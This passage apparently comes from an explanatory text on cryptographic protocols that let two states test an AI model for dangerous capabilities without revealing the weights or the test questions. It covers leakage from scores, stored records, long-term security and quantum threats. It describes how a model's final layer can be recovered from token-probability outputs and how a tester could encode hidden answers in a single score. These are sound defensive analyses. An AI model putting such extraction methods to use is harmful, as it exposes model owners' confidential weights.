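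How much B could learn depends on what the protocol releases. Some online services used to return a probability for each token that the model might write next. The smallest version of GPT-2 computes these from 768 internal numbers, which it multiplies by a fixed matrix to get about 50,000 scores. Every list of scores is therefore a combination of the matrix's 768 columns. Once an attacker has 768 independent lists, any further list is a combination of those, so the attacker can work out the model's width. The attacker can also recover the matrix from the lists, up to a change of coordinates. Zhou and colleagues report that researchers recovered this last layer from OpenAI's production models for less than $20, and estimated that it would cost less than $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. Providers then restricted access to the probabilities.

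A single score reveals far less, but B can learn more from it than A might expect. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the model always gives the same answer to the same question. B enters one question once, a second question twice, a third four times, and so on up to a ninth question 256 times. These fill 511 places, and B fills the rest with questions that have no right answer. If the score is 300, which is 256 + 32 + 8 + 4, B knows that the model answered the ninth, sixth, fourth and third questions correctly and the other five wrongly. Since A cannot see the questions, B could ask about A's military secrets instead of nerve agents.

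The protocol could reject repeated questions with a check like the one in *Senate*, which verifies that a list is in strictly ascending order and so has no duplicates. B could get around this by adding a space or changing a word in a repeated question. Limiting how much the result can express is safer, because B cannot learn more than that from a run, whatever questions it enters.

| Released result | Possible values | Most that B can learn per run |
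|---|---|---|
| Scores for 50,000 possible next tokens, 16 bits each | very many | 800,000 bits |
| Exact score from 0 to 1,000 | 1,001 | 10 bits |
| Score to the nearest 50 | 21 | 4.4 bits |
| Score above or below a threshold | 2 | 1 bit |

Ten tests with exact scores give B at most 100 bits, far too few to reconstruct even a model as small as BERT-base. B also could not train an imitation on the results, because it never gets the model's answers. But 100 bits can encode the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, and some of those answers could be valuable.

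Rounding the score does little harm to B's test. If the model can answer 60 percent of such questions, its score on 1,000 of them will vary by about 15 points either way depending on which ones B picks. Rounding to the nearest 50 changes the score by at most 25 points and cuts what B can learn by more than half. Reporting only whether the score passed a threshold would reveal even less, but B would not know whether the model had barely or far exceeded the limit. The protocol could also add a small random error to the score, using random numbers that neither state knows. B could average out the error by repeating the test, so this works only if the treaty limits the number of runs.

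B should also commit to the questions for all ten tests before the first one. Otherwise it could use each score to choose the next questions, which can narrow down a secret much faster than using fixed questions. The commitment would also let A ask to see the questions later if it suspected misuse, provided B was willing to reveal them.

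## How long the secrets stay secret after the computation

Rounding the score and limiting the number of tests restrict what B can learn from the results. But B also keeps every message A's machine sent during the runs. Some contain A's secrets in encrypted form, and B can store them until someone finds a way to break the encryption. A can do the same with B's messages.

Governments have been willing to work on intercepted messages for decades. In 1943, American codebreakers started work on Soviet telegrams that they could not read. The Soviet Union had encrypted them with one-time pads, lists of random numbers as long as the messages, which nobody can break if each page is used only once. But the Soviet printers had duplicated some pages, so the Americans could decipher some of the telegrams, and they continued the work until 1980.

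The practice is now called "harvest now, decrypt later". In *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026) estimate what it costs an eavesdropper to archive internet traffic. Collecting the messages would be easier for B than for an eavesdropper, because A sends them to B.

No check in a protocol can detect a party saving messages, since this does not change anything the party sends. Nor is it cheating, because a semi-honest party may keep its whole view of the run. In their usual form, all three security models guarantee that no feasible computation can extract more than the ideal model allows, but what is feasible changes over time. Moving from semi-honest to malicious security therefore does not make the secrets last longer.

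### Secrets that no computer can work out

The 55 that B received in the first multiplication example fits every weight from 0 to 99 equally well, so no computer, however fast, could work out the weight from it. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic secrecy. If A had instead sent the weight encrypted under a public key, the secrecy would be computational, because B could find the private key by trying every possibility and only the time this takes would protect the weight.

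*Secure Computability of Functions in the IT Setting with Dishonest Majority* (Künzler, Müller-Quade and Raub, 2009) describes long-term security, a level between computational and information-theoretic security. It assumes that the attacker's computing power is limited while the protocol runs but unlimited afterwards.

| Kind of security | Attacker's power during the run | Power to study the records later |
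|---|---|---|
| Computational | limited | limited |
| Long-term | limited | unlimited |
| Information-theoretic | unlimited | unlimited |

Long-term security would be enough for A and B. Each can be fairly sure that the other cannot break good encryption in the week a test takes, but neither knows what machines the other will have in 30 years.

### What a stored SPDZ record contains

Most of what B receives in SPDZ would never reveal A's secrets if a perfectly trustworthy party had handed out the random numbers. When A entered the weight 30, it announced 79, which is 30 minus the random number 52, modulo 101. This hides the weight as long as only A knows the 52. Random numbers also hide the factors in the masked values that the parties open for each multiplication.

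A and B have no such trustworthy party, so they made the 52 themselves during preprocessing. Suppose A chose 21, B chose 31, and the 52 is their sum. To make the tags, A encrypted its 21 and sent it to B. If B breaks this encryption 20 years later, it can recover the secret without examining any of the multiplications. It adds 21 and 31 to get 52, then adds the 79 to get 131, which is 30 modulo 101.

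All these ciphertexts use the same key, so B has to break only that key. At 12,000 numbers each, about 9,200 ciphertexts would hold all the weights of BERT-base.

With oblivious transfer, as in MASCOT, the secret leaks in another way. In the earlier example, A offered B the numbers 33 and 45, which differ by A's secret, 12. If B can later read both numbers, it can subtract one from the other to get the secret.

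Li and Song build their protocol on pseudorandom correlation generators, which have the same weakness in principle. A seed of a million bits can produce at most 2^1,000,000 lists, a tiny fraction of all possible lists of a billion numbers. A computer with unlimited power could therefore try every seed and keep the one that fits the stored record. Attacking the small protocol that distributed the seeds would take less computation.

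### What may break after the run

MACs only need to resist forgery until A has used the tags to decide whether to accept the score, because a forged tag can no longer deceive it after that. The 2012 version of SPDZ even publishes the key α at the end of each run. A 64-bit prime is enough for the tags because B gets only one guess at a tag during the run, but a 64-bit encryption key would be far too short for the weights because B can try keys for decades.

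Signatures on evidence have to stay secure for longer. If B's signature scheme is broken in 2040, anyone with a machine that can break it can forge a certificate of cheating dated 2027, and B can dismiss a genuine one as a forgery. A hash of the record deposited with other governments before the break would still prove that the record predates it, provided the hash function is still secure.

No commitment can both hide A's weights and bind A to them if computing power is unlimited. If only one set of weights fits the commitment, a computer can find it. If several sets fit, A could open the commitment to a different one. A would want a commitment that hides the weights forever and binds A only until the last audit. Public records made of ciphertexts bind forever but hide their contents only as long as the encryption holds.

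### Why two states cannot avoid the risk

Suppose everything about A's model and B's test is fixed except whether the model can answer a certain question and whether the test contains it. The score is one point higher only if both are true, so the two states are computing the AND of two secret bits, where 1 means "yes".

Künzler and colleagues show that two parties cannot compute AND with long-term security. A short calculation explains why. Let t be a complete record of the messages. What A sends at any point depends only on its own bit, its random numbers and the messages so far, and the same is true of B. The probability of the record is therefore a product of one factor for each party:

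P(t | A's bit is a, B's bit is b) = f(a) × g(b)

1. If A's bit is 0, the result is 0 whatever B's bit is, so A must not learn B's bit. The record must be equally likely in both cases, which means f(0)g(0) = f(0)g(1).
2. If B's bit is 0, B must not learn A's bit, so f(0)g(0) = f(1)g(0).
3. For any record that can occur when both bits are 0, neither f(0) nor g(0) is zero. It follows that g(0) = g(1) and f(0) = f(1).
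4. Each of these records is therefore equally likely for all four combinations of bits, and no other records can occur. If B's bit is 1, B sees the same records whether A's bit is 0 or 1, so it cannot tell whether the result is 0 or 1.

This proof does not apply when the protocol uses encryption, because the records in steps 1 and 2 can then differ. The secret stays hidden only as long as nobody can compute the difference.

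Some functions avoid this problem. If A and B only want to know whether their bits are equal, each can announce its bit, because the result would reveal it to the other anyway. Künzler and colleagues give another example, the Dutch flower auction, in which the price falls until someone buys. A test score does not avoid the problem, because it contains AND.

Assuming that encryption will hold for a limited time, such as a week, does not help either. *Everlasting Multi-Party Computation* (Unruh, 2013) explains that an attacker can follow the protocol exactly while it runs and use unlimited computing power afterwards. The proof above rules out security against such an attacker.

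The states can still choose whose secrets to expose to this risk. Some oblivious transfers hide the receiver's choice forever but protect the message the receiver didn't choose only by encryption. If A builds the garbled circuits and B evaluates them, A could learn about B's questions only through B's choices in these transfers. The questions could then stay secret forever, while the secrecy of A's weights would depend on encryption.

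This arrangement also best protects the weights against a cheating B, but a transformer makes the circuits enormous. At roughly 1,000 AND gates for a 32-bit multiplication and 32 bytes per gate, one garbled circuit for BERT-base's 22 billion operations would be about 700 terabytes, compared with 72 gigabytes of traffic for Mosformer.

### Three servers and their short keys

Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson proved in *Completeness theorems for non-cryptographic fault-tolerant distributed computation* (1988) that, with an honest majority, secrecy can be information-theoretic for every function. Their protocol keeps the inputs secret if fewer than half of the parties are corrupt but still follow the protocol, or if fewer than a third are malicious. Both limits are the best possible, so tolerating one malicious server takes at least four servers, unless the parties have a broadcast channel and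 accept a tiny chance of error.

Asharov and Lindell (2011), in *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation*, note that the result assumes private channels between the parties. In practice, only encryption keeps a link between two countries private. In the three-server example, B lacked only the 52 that A sent to C. B could record the encrypted traffic between A and C and break the encryption later.

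A and C could prevent this with a one-time pad that a courier carries on disks. For the 1,000-question test on Mosformer, the pad would have to cover 72 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks.

Fast three-server systems also give up information-theoretic secrecy inside the protocol. After each multiplication, the servers have to mask their results with random numbers that add up to zero. To avoid sending these numbers, each pair of servers usually shares a short key and uses it to compute the same stream of random-looking numbers. Each server adds the number from one of its keys and subtracts the number from the other. If the next numbers are 17 for A and B, 60 for B and C, and 34 for C and A, the masks could be 17 − 34 = −17 for A, 60 − 17 = 43 for B, and 34 − 60 = −26 for C, which add up to zero.

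| Server | Result | Mask | Masked result modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 17 − 34 | 85 |
| B | 75 | 60 − 17 | 18 |
| C | 65 | 34 − 60 | 39 |

The masked results still add up to 42 modulo 100. If A sends its 85 to B, B can remove the 17 but not the 34. If B ever finds the key that A and C share, it can calculate the 34 and recover A's result, 2. Because B knows its own input, it can then narrow the share it lacks to two possible values, 2 and 52. A few more multiplications with the same weight would probably let B tell which one is right.

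No existing computer could come close to finding a 128-bit key by trial, and a 256-bit key would probably be out of reach of quantum computers too. These keys are more often at risk because the servers agree on them over the internet with encryption that a quantum computer could break. In Mosformer, by Cheng and colleagues, the servers prepare comparison keys in advance. These keys are much shorter than the tables they represent, which is possible only because their secrecy is computational.

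### Everlasting security

The proof about AND assumes that the parties can copy every message and study it later, which does not hold for photons. Unruh shows that parties can compute any function with everlasting security, a stricter version of long-term security, if they have a channel for photons and a device called a signature card. The protocol builds on an older method of oblivious transfer.

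1. A sends B a series of photons. Each carries a random bit, encoded in one of two ways that A picks at random.
2. B guesses the encoding of each photon and measures it. A wrong guess gives a random result and destroys the bit.
3. B commits to its guesses and results. A asks B to open some of these commitments, to make sure that B has measured the photons and not stored them.
4. A reveals the encodings, so B now knows which of its guesses were right. It sorts the photons into a group it read correctly and a group it did not, and names the groups in an order that depends on which message it wants.
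5. A masks one message with the bits of each group. B can read only the message masked with the bits it knows.

B cannot recover the other message in 20 years, because B's record does not contain the bits that masked that message. The commitments have to bind B only until step 4.

Ordinary commitments are not enough, because a party with a quantum computer can commit to several values at once and so avoid measuring anything. The signature card signs messages for its owner without revealing the signing key, even to the owner. It prevents the attack because the owner must have the card sign one definite value to make a valid commitment. Müller-Quade and Unruh had already used such cards for long-lasting commitments over ordinary networks. Unruh shows that neither the cards nor the photons alone are enough for oblivious transfer.

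A and B would therefore have to trust whoever made the cards, much as they would the maker of an enclave, but only during the run, since a signing key that leaks a year later does no harm. A transformer would also need a vast number of transfers, and each would use up its own photons.

Photons can also protect the link between two servers. In quantum key distribution, the servers use photons to agree on a secret key and signatures to verify each other's identity. Unruh proves that breaking the signatures later does not reveal the key. But such links typically produce at most a few million key bits per second. At a million bits per second, generating a one-time pad for 72 terabytes would take 18 years, so the courier would be quicker.

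### What a quantum computer would break

A large quantum computer is the most likely way for old messages to become readable. In 1994, Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers and computing discrete logarithms. According to *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026), the algorithm threatened RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves, the three main public-key schemes of the time. The table applies this to the parts of an MPC protocol.

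| Building block | Used for | Against a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Random shares and masked numbers | SPDZ's online phase | safe |
| Lattice-based homomorphic encryption | SPDZ's preprocessing | thought safe |
| AES and hash functions with long keys | garbled gates, masks from short keys | thought safe |
| Oblivious transfer from elliptic curves | garbled circuits, MASCOT | broken |
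| RSA and elliptic-curve key exchange | links between machines | broken |
| RSA and elliptic-curve signatures | certificates of cheating | later forgeries possible |

SPDZ already uses a type of encryption that cryptographers consider safe. In practice, the weak points are the links between machines and the few hundred oblivious transfers from which a protocol derives all the others.

Calling a scheme "thought safe" means that nobody has published an attack on it. In 2022, two Belgian researchers published an attack that broke SIKE, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. SIKE had reached the fourth round of a competition run by NIST, the American standards institute.

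NIST published its first standards from this competition in August 2024. ML-KEM lets two machines agree on a key, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA are signature schemes. The first two rely on lattices, and SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. In March 2025, NIST also chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. These schemes would replace those in the last two rows of the table. None of them is an oblivious transfer, so A and B would have to use a design from the research literature for that.

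### How large a machine it would take

Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break public-key encryption have fallen quickly. They count physical qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits, most of which are used to correct errors. Farkas (2026), in *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*, reports that the 2019 estimate for breaking 2,048-bit RSA was 20 million qubits. Craig Gidney of Google lowered it to under a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025). Two estimates from 2026 are even lower. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) use single atoms as qubits in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, and Pappalardo and colleagues use superconducting circuits called cat qubits.

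| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | about 102,000 | 97 days |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | up to 26,000 | about 10 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | at most about 30,000 | about an hour |

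These machines do not exist. Cain and colleagues write that today's most advanced quantum processors have at most a few hundred physical qubits. Other experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms at once, but did not compute with them.

Pappalardo and colleagues also assume that one of the two kinds of qubit error practically never happens. This would require cat qubits that go about 100 years without such an error, far longer than anyone has measured. If these errors happened about once an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. Farkas adds that the paper has not passed peer review. Both 2026 groups include employees of companies that develop the hardware they analyse, which may make them optimistic. Still, even ten times the 2026 figures would be well below the 2019 estimate.

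### The timing rule for weights and questions

Encryption Consulting, a security company, describes the usual way to judge how urgent the problem is, a rule named after the cryptographer Michele Mosca. Data are at risk if

X + Y > Z

where X is how long the data must stay secret, Y is how long it will take to switch to safer cryptography, and Z is the time until someone can break the old kind. The last test before the switch takes place in Y years, and its secrets must hold for another X years after that.

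Suppose A and B start testing now with oblivious transfers based on elliptic curves and switch after four years. A model that leads today will probably be ordinary in three years, because rivals catch up and A itself builds better ones, so X is 3 for the weights. Knowledge about weapons stays sensitive much longer. The United States still keeps details of its 1945 atomic bombs classified, so 50 years is a cautious guess for B's questions. The table shows how long the secrets from the last test before the switch would be exposed.

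| Secret | X | Y | X + Y | Break in 5 years | Break in 10 years | Break in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's weights | 3 | 4 | 7 | 2 years | not exposed | not exposed |
| B's questions | 50 | 4 | 54 | 49 years | 44 years | 34 years |

A has more to lose during a run, but B has more to lose over decades, because B cannot make the dangerous knowledge in its old questions secret again by writing new ones. A's weights could matter for longer than three years if they revealed how A trains its models, or if A kept building new models from the old one.

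Mosca's rule is meant for organisations with old systems. A and B would be building a new one, so they could use lattice-based cryptography from the first test and reduce Y to zero. That would be enough to protect the weights. Keeping the questions secret would then depend on lattice-based cryptography resisting every attack for 50 years, which nobody can promise. Shor found his algorithm for breaking RSA 17 years after RSA was invented.

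The states could also try to make sure that no record survives by keeping both machines in one guarded building and destroying them after the test. This would work only if nobody had smuggled out a copy first. The 9,200 ciphertexts that cover BERT-base, at roughly a megabyte each, would fit on a memory card. B would be safest using only questions whose disclosure in 20 or 30 years it could accept, such as ones that test a skill needed for making nerve agents without describing any step of the process.
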